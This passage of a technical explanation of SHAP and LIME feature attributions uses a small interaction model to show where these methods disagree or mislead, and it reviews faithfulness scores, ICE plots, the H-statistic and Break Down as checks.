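where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one other feature, and 1/3 when S contains both other features.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, justify this rule with three properties:

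- Local accuracy: the attributions and the average prediction add up to the prediction. This is efficiency under another name.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets an attribution of 0. This has no effect on a table row with every value filled in.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its attribution does not fall.

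Lundberg and Lee state that only one additive explanation has all three properties, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a detailed proof. The explanation is unique only once the analyst chooses a value function. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the observational value function but approximate it with the interventional one by assuming that features are independent. None of the three properties requires an attribution to predict what happens when someone changes a feature.

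The exact formula needs v(S) for every subset of features, so Lundberg and Lee also propose Kernel SHAP, which estimates all the attributions with one weighted regression. It samples subsets, estimates the expected output for each, and fits a weighted sum that has one term for each known feature. The weight of a subset is

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset with one known feature weighs 70 times as much as a subset with five. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the sum to match both the average prediction and the actual prediction.

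LIME's usual weights do not enforce these two matches, so its coefficients generally do not add up to the prediction minus the average. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (*Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, 2022) show that LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear model by squared error to inputs with some features switched off, and differ only in how they weight those inputs.

### What each method does with an interaction

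In the small model f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at the input (+1, +1, +1), SHAP divides the product term equally between x2 and x3. If x2 arrives before x3, the expected output does not change, because the product still averages to 0. If x2 arrives after x3, the expected output rises by 2. Each case makes up half of the orders, so x2 gets an attribution of 1. The formula gives the same result:

φ_2 = (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·0 + (1/6)·2 + (1/3)·2 = 1

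By the same calculation, x3 has an attribution of 1. Adding x1 always raises the expected output by 1, so x1's attribution is also 1, and SHAP returns (1, 1, 1).

The same reasoning applies to larger interactions. If a joint effect averages to 0 whenever any of its k features is unknown, it appears only when the last of them becomes known. Each feature is last in 1/k of the orders, so each gets 1/k of the effect. The shares are equal because SHAP averages over orders, not because the formula 2·x2·x3 makes x2 responsible for exactly half of the effect. SHAP interaction values, an extension of the method, keep the joint effect separate.

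LIME has no fixed rule for dividing a joint effect. A simplified version of the method makes this easy to calculate. It keeps all three features, makes copies of (+1, +1, +1) by flipping each value independently with probability p, and fits a weighted sum by ordinary least squares. A higher p means a wider neighbourhood. (Weighting all eight inputs by LIME's exponential formula, with ordinary straight-line distance, gives the same fit when p = 1 / (1 + exp(4/σ²)).)

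Let z2 and z3 be the values of x2 and x3 in a copy. Each has a mean of m = 1 − 2p and a variance of 1 − m². Because the flips are independent, the slope for x2 is the covariance of the output with z2, divided by the variance of z2:

Cov(2·z2·z3, z2) = 2·(m − m³) = 2m·(1 − m²)

slope for x2 = 2m·(1 − m²) / (1 − m²) = 2m

The slope for x3 is also 2m, and the slope for x1 is 1 at every width. LIME therefore returns (1, 2m, 2m).

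| Flip probability p | m | Slopes for x1, x2, x3 | Fitted value at (+1, +1, +1) | Share of local variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1, 1.6, 1.6 | 2.92 | 81% |
| close to 0 | close to 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 3 | close to 100% |

In the widest neighbourhood, the product term disappears, as it does in a partial dependence plot. In the narrowest, the fit gives x2 and x3 a slope of 2 each. Flipping x2 changes its value by two units, so the fit correctly predicts that the output will fall by 4. But if x2 and x3 both flip, the fit predicts −5, while the true output is still 3.

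Concision and width also interact. At p = 0.1 with K = 2, LIME would keep x2 and x3 and drop x1. At p = 0.5, x1 would be the only feature with a non-zero coefficient. Two analysts could therefore give short explanations of the same prediction that share no features.

By default, the widely used version of LIME for tables sorts each feature's values into bins and records only whether a copy falls into the same bin as the original. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that its coefficients go to 0 as the neighbourhood's width approaches 0, whereas in the simplified version they approach local slopes. For a model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign when the width changed. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of the algorithm, advises users not to give much weight to the size of the coefficients.

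### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used local explanations at work, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They judged disagreement mainly by the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, since LIME returns coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a total.

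The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. One of these, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. Disagreement was generally as strong or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression, and it was severe for text, where each word is a feature. On images, however, the rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches. These comparisons do not show that interactions caused the disagreement, because the datasets and models also differed in other ways.

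LIME and SHAP can agree on which features matter on average and still disagree about individual predictions. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, explained 200 predictions for each of three datasets on income and credit. The two methods agreed well on the average importance of each feature, especially in the two datasets with only eight features. But for most features, their ranks on individual inputs showed statistically significant differences. On the income data, LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher, while SHAP tended to rank occupation and race higher. A bank that compared the methods only on average importance could therefore still give a customer different main reasons depending on which method it used. The significance tests show that the differences are systematic, but they don't measure how large the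 differences are for a typical person.

Han and colleagues explain why such disagreement is unavoidable. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem: if no simple model can match the original everywhere, any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in another. In the small model, every weighted sum of the three features is wrong by at least 2 on some input. The narrow LIME fit is exact when only one feature flips but wrong by 8 when x2 and x3 both flip. Which method is best therefore depends on which changes to the input matter to the analyst.

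Some of the disagreement is sampling noise. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeatedly explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people. The median rank correlation between two runs on the same person was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Kernel SHAP used 1,500 sampled subsets and LIME used 5,000 altered copies, so the comparison applies to those settings, not to equal amounts of computation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable than LIME in a test on synthetic data.

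A stable explanation can still fit the model poorly. In Patel's study, LIME's weighted sums reproduced a median of 54.5% of the variance in the model's outputs around each person, and a fifth of them reproduced less than half. The SHAP values added up almost exactly to the prediction, but they do so by construction, even for a model with many interactions.

Patel also tested how much the attributions depend on how a feature is recorded. He replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three equally wide age bands before giving it to the model. The predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people. For 94% of people, the class stayed the same but the SHAP value for age changed by more than it normally varies between repeated runs. The three most important features typically stayed the same. The model did receive a different age, so the shift was not an error in SHAP, but it is a reason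 to trust the order of the top features more than their exact values.

Where researchers know the correct attributions, SHAP has tended to come closer to them than LIME. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) compared several methods on thousands of synthetic problems and found SHAP the most accurate. Every method's errors grew with the number and order of interactions. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) examined a logistic regression that predicted deaths in hospital from clinical notes. For one patient, SHAP's top words matched the model's own almost exactly, while LIME's list shared only two words with the model's. This is a single example, but the model's linear score had no interactions that would have made LIME's task harder.

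Practitioners have no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues selected pairs of explanations that strongly disagreed and showed them to 25 people. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. The most common reasons they gave for their choices were that a method had better theory or was more recent, and that an explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who met such conflicts in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, and another 36% described no clear way to resolve them. Matching intuition is a poor test if the explanation is meant to show whether the model behaves unexpectedly.

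Agreement between methods also does not show that an explanation is complete. At p = 0.25, the simplified LIME and SHAP both return (1, 1, 1) for the small model, but neither list shows that x2 and x3 act together.

### Different models with identical SHAP values

The additive model g = x1 + x2 + x3 from the first section is only one of infinitely many that share f's prediction, average and SHAP values at (+1, +1, +1). For any number c, the model

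x1 + c·x2 + c·x3 + 2(1 − c)·x2·x3

also has a prediction of 3, an average of 0 and SHAP values of (1, 1, 1). The value for x2 is c from its own term plus 1 − c from half of the product term, which is always 1. Setting c to 1 gives g, and setting it to 0 gives f.

| Model | Output at (+1, +1, +1) | Average output | SHAP values | Output after x2 changes to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 | 3 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
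| g = x1 + x2 + x3 | 3 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 − 2·x2·x3 | 3 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| x1 + 3·x2 + 3·x3 − 4·x2·x3 | 3 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 5 |

Changing x2 lowers the output of f and g, leaves the third model's output unchanged and raises the fourth's. This proves that a reader can have an additive explanation that is correct by its own rule, along with the prediction and the average, and still not know whether changing one feature will lower the output, raise it or leave it the same. The SHAP values are already exact, so calculating them more precisely would not help.

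The proof depends on what the reader knows about the model. A reader who knew the model was additive, with independent features of ±1, could reconstruct g completely from its average and SHAP values. The attributions become ambiguous only when the model may contain interactions.

A measure of fit would also distinguish f from g. At p = 0.25, LIME returns the same slopes for both, but its weighted sum accounts for all of the local variance of g and only half of that of f. Similarly, Kernel SHAP's regression matches the expected output of g for every subset of known features, but for f it is off by 1 on four of the eight subsets. A list of SHAP values alone doesn't show this difference. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) addresses the problem with a method that looks for interactions behind individual predictions.

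### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result of this kind. The result concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds to a small change in one feature, for example whether it rises or falls as income increases. The user may apply any rule to the attributions to decide between the two possibilities.

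They judge a rule by two rates. Its sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling output when the output does fall, and its specificity is the chance of recognising a rising output when it does rise. Both are worst cases over all the models that the user considers possible. Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, or 1 in total. The theorem states that no rule can do better:

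specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies efficiency (which Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness) and linearity. Here, linearity means that in an additive model, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own term. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

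The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the background data lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues note that a similar proof would work for features with enough separate values.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour farther away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

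The four models in the table illustrate the theorem but are not instances of it, because their features have only two values.

A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose the feature is 0 at the input and the background data are spread between −1 and 1. By efficiency, the feature's attribution is f(0) minus the average output. Let the output equal the feature's value between −0.1 and 0.1, so f(0) is 0 and the function is increasing there. Changing the function outside this range can change the average without affecting the output near the input. The attribution is 1 if the average is −1, and −1 if the average is 1. Both attributions are also possible if the function is decreasing between −0.1 and 0.1, so the attribution does not reveal whether the function is increasing or decreasing at the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since such a model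 may depend only on this feature.

SHAP can fail where a simpler method, the gradient, succeeds because SHAP depends on distant background data. The gradient is the model's slope at the input and does not depend on background data. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. It has no such guarantee for larger changes.

Because the theorem concerns worst cases, it does not show that attributions mislead for a typical trained model. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They explained 20 predictions per network and compared the attributions with the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data,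 but on images every method was close to guessing.

These experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem because they tested only particular ways of reading the attributions. To decide whether increasing a feature would raise the output, Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether its attribution exceeded a threshold, a reading they chose because published applications use it. This reading fails even for a linear model. Lundberg and Lee show that when features are independent, the SHAP value in a linear model is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. If higher income raises the score, a person with a below-average income gets a negative attribution for income, even though earning more would raise their score. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a common practice. The theorem also rules out better readings, but only when the model could be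 almost anything.

The models that Bilodeau and colleagues use as counterexamples are simple, with a few straight pieces. This weakens the objection in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) that the theorem is unsurprising because nobody should expect a linear explanation to capture a highly non-linear model. *Sum-of-Parts* makes a stronger point by proving that attributions to single features can fail for very simple functions, and it proposes attributions to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit for rankings of correlated features.

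*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) examines how much a user must already know about a model for an explanation to be informative, meaning that it narrows down how the model could classify other inputs, beyond what the prediction alone reveals. SHAP values are not informative when the model could be any decision tree, but they are if the user knows the tree is shallow. This result is more useful than a general verdict on SHAP because it suggests telling the reader something about the model's complexity along with the attributions.

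### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define exactly what they want to know, then run the model on inputs that answer it. For the small model, one run at (+1, −1, +1) shows that changing x2 lowers the output to −1. That run distinguishes all four models in the table, which their SHAP values cannot do. Seven runs, one for each of the other inputs, describe the model completely.

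With continuous features, a user cannot test every value, but a limit on how steep the model can be makes a sample sufficient. Suppose that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, and the user wants to detect any change larger than ε when a feature moves by up to δ. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm when the output does not change, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

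1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))^n

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect an effect more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features, such as ten pixels covered by a watermark, would require about 20,000 runs under the same conditions.

Mothilal and Tan searched for changes that would reverse individual predictions on a credit dataset with 20 features. Changing only one of the top three features from LIME or SHAP reversed the prediction in fewer than half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three succeeded almost every time, though that group had an advantage because it offered 17 features to change instead of one. Even so, an applicant who assumed that changing the top-ranked feature would reverse the decision would often have been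 wrong, and a direct search would have shown this before the applicant acted.

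## Checking what a short explanation leaves out

Before relying on a short explanation, a practitioner can also run the model on changed inputs and check how well the explanation predicts its outputs. The practitioner can then check whether the model contains interactions between features, and then whether the features depend on each other in the data. The prediction test comes first because it measures how much the explanation misses, and the other two checks help explain why. Each check can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

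### Predicting the model on changed inputs

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts the model's outputs when the inputs change. To measure this, an analyst chooses a set of changed inputs, writes down the output that the explanation implies for each, runs the model on all of them, and computes

share of variance reproduced = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the model's outputs)

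A share of 1 means that the explanation predicts the output perfectly. A share of 0 means that it predicts no better than always using the average output, and a negative share means that it predicts worse.

For the model f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, the SHAP values at (+1, +1, +1) are 1, 1 and 1. A reader who takes them as slopes would predict the output as x1 + x2 + x3. Over all eight combinations of ±1 inputs, this prediction has a mean squared error of 6, while the variance of f is 5, so the share of variance explained is 1 − 6/5 = −0.2. The best additive approximation is x1 alone, which has a mean squared error of 4 and explains a share of 0.2.

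If one set of attributions explains only a low share of the variance, the cause may be the method or a reader's misunderstanding of what its numbers mean, and another additive explanation might do better. No additive explanation can do better than the best additive approximation, which here misses 80% of the variance, so the analyst has to describe the interaction or warn readers not to use the explanation to predict changes.

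A poor straight-line fit can be mistaken for a sign of interactions, because straight lines also miss curves. For example, a straight line reproduces almost none of a U-shaped effect. Fitting a free curve for each feature separates the two causes. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, trained three versions of a model on house values in 506 Boston neighbourhoods. The prediction error, relative to always guessing the median, was 0.49 with straight lines, 0.37 with curves and 0.33 with interactions as well, so most of what the straight lines missed was curvature. In a simulation with strong interactions, the errors in recovering the true function were 0.58, 0.43 and 0.18, so the interactions mattered more there.

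A high share can also hide large errors, because it is an average. If two features interact for only 1% of people, an additive explanation may reproduce nearly all the variance and still be badly wrong for all of them. Listing the cases with the largest errors takes little effort and helps catch such failures.

### Scores that rank explanations differently

Researchers have proposed many other faithfulness scores, which can disagree about which explanation is best. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change that the attributions predict and the change that occurs:

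infidelity = E[ ( φ·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

Here I is the change to the input, and φ·I multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds the results. Lower is better. The score depends on which changes the analyst tries, as three explanations of f at (+1, +1, +1) show:

| Attributions | Infidelity when exactly one feature flips | Infidelity when all combinations of flips are equally likely |
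|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 10.67 | 8 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.67 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 16 |

A very narrow LIME fit approaches the attributions 1, 2 and 2. These attributions have no error for single flips but are the worst of the three for combinations, because they are off by 8 when x2 and x3 both flip.

The other two scores judge a selected set of features instead of a list of numbers. DeYoung and colleagues designed them for text classifiers:

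- Sufficiency is the fall in the output when the model keeps only the selected features. A small fall is good, because it means these features are enough to support the prediction.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the model loses the selected features. A large fall is good, because it means the prediction depends on them.

Suppose an explanation of the small model may name only one feature, and we use the expected output when features are absent. Keeping only x1 lowers the output from 3 to 1, while keeping only x2 lowers it to 0, so x1 has the better sufficiency. Removing x1 lowers the output to 2, while removing x2 lowers it to 1, so x2 has the better comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three scores can rank explanations in opposite orders. They argue that evaluators must justify their choice of score by the explanation's purpose. For example,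 someone who wants to know the effect of changing one thing should test single changes, even if another score is more popular.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation. The analyst picks a subset size, resets many feature subsets of that size to reference values, and correlates the sum of each subset's attributions with the resulting drop in the model's output. The score ranges from −1 to 1, as does the Faithfulness Estimate that *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses for tabular models.

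The result can depend on the subset size. For example, LIME returned the attributions 1, 1.6 and 1.6 with a flip probability of 0.1. Resetting one feature at a time to its average of 0 lowers the output by 1, 2 and 2, which gives a correlation of 1. When two features are reset at a time, x2 and x3 have the largest total attribution but cause the smallest fall, and the correlation is −1. The SHAP values 1, 1 and 1 have no correlation score, because every subset of a given size has the same total.

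The result also depends on the reference values. Resetting x2 and x3 to 0 lowers the output by 2, but resetting both to −1 leaves it unchanged. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the choice of reference values strongly affects how attribution methods rank in deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore features in order of attribution and track the output.

Sarpong and Commey cite tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one faithfulness score was often ranked lowest by another. They recommend reporting several scores and where they disagree. *XAI-Units* (2025) adds that such scores usually give only a rough comparison between methods, because nobody knows the correct attributions for most models. The share of variance reproduced is easier to interpret if the analyst also states which changes were used to calculate it.

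### Plotting length against faithfulness

The simplest measure of length is the number of elements in the explanation. It treats a list with one dominant feature the same as a list with equal entries, so Bhatt and colleagues use entropy instead. They divide the absolute value of each attribution by the total, to give shares P_i, and compute

entropy = −Σ P_i · ln(P_i)

Entropy is 0 when one feature has all the credit and ln(d) when d features share it equally. For the attributions 1, 1 and 1, it is ln 3, or about 1.10. Entropy can understate the length of an explanation. If one feature has 90% of the credit and a hundred others have 0.1% each, the entropy is only 0.79, although the list has 101 entries. Entropy is therefore a poor guide to length unless the analyst deletes the small entries and measures faithfulness again.

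To compare explanations, the analyst plots each one as a point, with length on the horizontal axis and the share of variance reproduced on the vertical axis. These are the points for the small model over all eight inputs, with a pair of features counted as one element:

| Explanation | Elements | Entropy | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| x1 + x2 + x3 | 3 | 1.10 | −20% |
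| 2·x2·x3 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| x1 + 2·x2·x3 | 2 | 0.64 | 100% |

An explanation is a poor choice if another is at least as short and reproduces more. This rules out all but the last two, and the choice between them depends on whether the remaining 20% is worth a second element. The analyst should be concerned if every additive explanation lies far below a slightly longer one that includes an interaction. If the analyst plots only additive explanations, this gap is not visible and x1 looks like the best available. Counting a pair as one element favours interactions, because a pair may take a reader longer to understand than a single feature.

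### Individual curves and SHAP dependence plots

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot is the quickest way to look for interactions. For each row, the analyst varies one feature, keeps the row's other values, and draws the model's predictions as a curve. The average of these curves is the partial dependence plot. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues introduced ICE plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) because the average can hide opposite effects. They simulated 1,000 rows in which one feature had a slope of +5 or −5, depending on the sign of another feature, and trained boosted trees on them. The partial dependence plot was nearly flat, while the individual curves clearly rose or fell.

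Parallel curves mean that the feature has no interactions, since the other features only shift the curve up or down. Curves that cross or have different shapes are a sign of interactions. Differences in height can make the shapes hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also draw centred curves, which all start at 0, and derivative curves, which show the slope at each value. Without interactions, the derivative curves coincide.

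In their example from a depression trial, an average concealed differences between patients. They modelled the symptom scores of 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average predicted difference between the treatments was close to zero, but changing an individual patient's treatment changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, a span of almost 20% of the range of observed scores. Colouring the curves by marital status revealed one of the interactions: the model generally predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

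Non-parallel curves do not always indicate an interaction worth reporting. A classifier may add up its features' effects on the log-odds scale and then convert the total to a probability. Raising the log-odds by 1 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. The curves are then parallel on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale, so it helps to plot the curves on both scales.

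Parts of a curve may describe inputs that never occur. In a model of wine quality, Goldstein and colleagues found that the predicted score for many low-alcohol wines fell and then rose with pH, but the data contained no such wines at the pH values where the score rose. Marking each row's actual value on its curve makes this visible. ICE plots can miss interactions too. *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, warns that a plot with many curves can become too crowded to read. Drawing only a sample of the curves solves this but may leave out a small group that behaves differently.

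A SHAP dependence plot looks for the same problem in attributions that the analyst has already computed. It has one point per row, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, show that an interventional SHAP value is the feature's main effect plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it:

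φ_k = main effect of k + ½ · (its two-way interactions) + ⅓ · (its three-way interactions) + …

A feature's main effect depends only on that feature's value, so if rows with the same value have different SHAP values for it, the difference must come from interactions. In the small model, all points for x1 = +1 lie at 1, while the points for x2 = +1 lie at +1 or −1, depending on x3.

This vertical spread shrinks as the order of the interaction grows, so a four-way interaction appears at only a quarter of its size and is easy to overlook. Sampling noise in Kernel SHAP can cause spread without any interaction, which the analyst can check by explaining the same rows twice. Observational SHAP values are unsuitable for this test because dependence in the data can cause spread even when the model has no interactions. For example, if a model returns x1 alone but the data also contain the proxy x4,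 the observational value for x1 = +1 is 0.6 when x4 is +1 and 1.4 when x4 is −1.

### Friedman's H-statistic

Both plots can show that a feature interacts, but the analyst still has to find out with which other features and how strongly. The H-statistic of Friedman and Popescu measures this for a pair. It compares the partial dependence on both features together with the sum of their separate partial dependences, after shifting each to average 0:

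H²_jk = Σ [ PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k ]² / Σ PD_jk²

with both sums running over the rows of the data. The result is the share of the pair's joint effect that the two separate effects miss. For x2 and x3 in the small model, the joint effect is 2·x2·x3 and both separate effects are 0, so H² is 4/4 = 1. For x1 and x2, the joint effect is simply x1, which the separate effect of x1 reproduces, so H² is 0.

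A second version measures how strongly one feature interacts with all the others together:

H²_j = Σ [ f − PD_j − PD_rest ]² / Σ f²

where PD_rest is the partial dependence on every feature except j, and f also has an average of 0. This gives 0 for x1 and 0.8 for x2 and x3, which is also the gap between their total and first-order Sobol indices. Software may report the square root. According to R Documentation's *Interaction*, the iml package does so, and would therefore show 0.8 as 0.89.

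Friedman and Popescu first test whether each feature interacts with any other. They then test pairs only for the features that stand out, and triples only where a feature interacts with more than one other. They tried this on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 features, 92 of which had no effect, and correctly found one three-way interaction and a separate two-way interaction. In the Boston housing data, they found that the number of rooms interacted with air pollution and with the pupil–teacher ratio, but found no three-way interaction involving rooms.

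Starting with pairs would be riskier, because every pairwise test can miss an interaction of three features. Suppose the model is a + b + c + a·b·c, where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Averaging over c removes the product, so H² is 0 for the pair a and b, and likewise for the other pairs. The single-feature version of H² is 0.25 for each feature. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) formally states the usual definition, that features interact if no sum of functions that each leave out one of them can reproduce the model. By this definition, a and b interact even though their pairwise H² is 0, because changing b alters the effect of a whenever c is fixed.

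A large H can also come from a trivial interaction. In the model 10·x1 + 0.01·x2·x3, the pair x2 and x3 again has an H² of 1, although their product accounts for only a millionth of the variance. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model when only influential interactions matter. *Feature Interaction* recommends plotting the square root of the numerator, which is in the units of the model's output. It also notes that correlated features can inflate H, sometimes above 1.

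Small samples make H unreliable. If the analyst averages over only 20 rows, c will rarely average exactly 0, and part of the three-way product will look like an interaction between a and b. Using more rows takes much more computation, because one pair can require 2n² predictions for n rows, or two million for 1,000 rows. *Feature Interaction* recommends repeating the calculation to check whether the result is stable.

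Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about nine or ten pairs even if none interacted. Tsang and colleagues point out that this problem grows exponentially with the order of the interactions. It also affects other pairwise tests, such as the t-test Xu and colleagues use to group features, unless the analyst corrects for the number of tests.

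An interaction in the model may not exist in the process that produced the data. If a feature has a curved effect and another feature closely tracks it, the model can approximate the curve by multiplying the two. To test for this, Friedman and Popescu fit a model without interactions, shuffle its errors and add them to its predictions to create artificial outcomes, then retrain the original type of model on these outcomes and compute H again. Repeating this shows how large H can get when no real interaction exists.

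Goldstein and colleagues turn the same idea into a visual test. They hide the real ICE plot among 19 plots from artificial data, so a viewer guessing at random has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it out. The real plot was easy to identify for the depression trial but much harder for the effect of pH on wine. An interaction that fails this test is still in the model, so an explanation of the model's predictions should report it.

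### Changing the order of the features

The checks so far describe the model over a dataset. For a single prediction, Gosiewska and Biecek test whether the contributions depend on the order in which the features are revealed. Their Break Down method reveals the features in one chosen order and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. (Removing the features in the reverse order gives the same numbers.) SHAP averages these contributions over all orders, which hides how much they vary.

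Their example is a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a two-year-old boy in second class, it gave a survival probability of 0.964. The explanations were:

| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break Down: sex, class, age | Break Down: sex, age, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Sex | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Ticket class | −0.03 | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.48 |

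LIME and SHAP give opposite signs to all three features. The two Break Down orders show part of the reason. Second class slightly lowers the expected survival of a male passenger of unknown age, but greatly raises it if he is known to be a small child. Age and class together add 74.6 percentage points in both orders, and only the split between them changes. Gosiewska and Biecek therefore propose iBreakDown, a method that can give such a pair a single entry.

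To run the test on another prediction, the analyst draws perhaps 100 random orders and records the range of each feature's contributions. A wide range is a warning, especially if it includes both positive and negative values. In the small model at (+1, +1, +1), the range is 0 to 2 for x2 and x3, while x1 always contributes 1. Gosiewska and Biecek call this spread uncertainty, but unlike sampling error, it does not shrink when the analyst draws more orders. A small number of orders can miss it, however, if an interaction appears only after several features are known.

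Gosiewska and Biecek also applied iBreakDown to 50 predictions from each of four models on 28 datasets. Their detailed counts show interactions in 2,036 of the 5,600 explanations, or 36%, although the paper's text gives the figure as about 71%. The rate was 51% for random forests and 15% for boosted trees with a single split each. They treat the single-split model as additive, so its interactions look like false alarms, which they attribute to correlations in the data. But their algorithm fills in unknown features without regard to correlation, which should give an interaction of exactly 0 for any additive model. A better explanation may be that boosted classifiers usually add up their trees on the log-odds scale, so they are not additive in probabilities.

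### Dependence between features

Interactions become harder to read from SHAP values when the features also depend on each other. Hiabu and colleagues give an example with the model x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, where both features have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3. For a person with x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the interventional expected outputs are:

| Known features | Expected output |
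|---|---|
| none | 0.6 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | −0.7 |
| both | −1.1 |

The average output is 0.6 because the product of two correlated features does not average to 0. Learning x1 first raises the expected output by 0.4, and learning it after x2 lowers it by 0.4. The SHAP value of x1 is the average of the two:

φ_1 = ½ · (0.4 − 0.4) = 0

The SHAP value of x1 is 0 because its main effect of +0.4 and its half of the interaction, −0.4, cancel. Raising x1 by 1 while x2 stays at −0.7 would lower the output by 0.4, although a reader who sees the 0 may conclude that the model ignores x1. Without the correlation between the features, the SHAP value would have been 0.3. An interaction can also produce a zero when the features are uncorrelated, for example at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1.

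Switching to the observational value function removes this zero but introduces another error. If the features follow a normal distribution, the observational value for x1 is positive, at about 0.41, even though raising x1 would lower the output. Feature x1 gets part of this credit because it helps predict x2, just as the proxy x4 gets observational credit because it helps predict x1.

Hiabu and colleagues conclude that, when features are correlated, local explanations cannot be meaningful unless they specify all interactions. This claim is too strong for additive models, where an interventional SHAP value equals the feature's own effect however strong the correlation is. It is a fair warning about models with interactions, so the result of the earlier checks matters here.

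The analyst can measure the dependence between features and compute both kinds of attribution. A feature with a large observational value and an interventional value near 0 may be a proxy that the model ignores, or its effects may cancel out, as in this example. An ICE plot can distinguish the two, because the curves of an unused feature are flat. Strong correlation alone does not indicate a problem if the model is additive and extrapolates sensibly. Features can also be strongly dependent when their correlation is weak. For example, points spread evenly around a ring have a correlation of 0 even though one feature almost determines the other.

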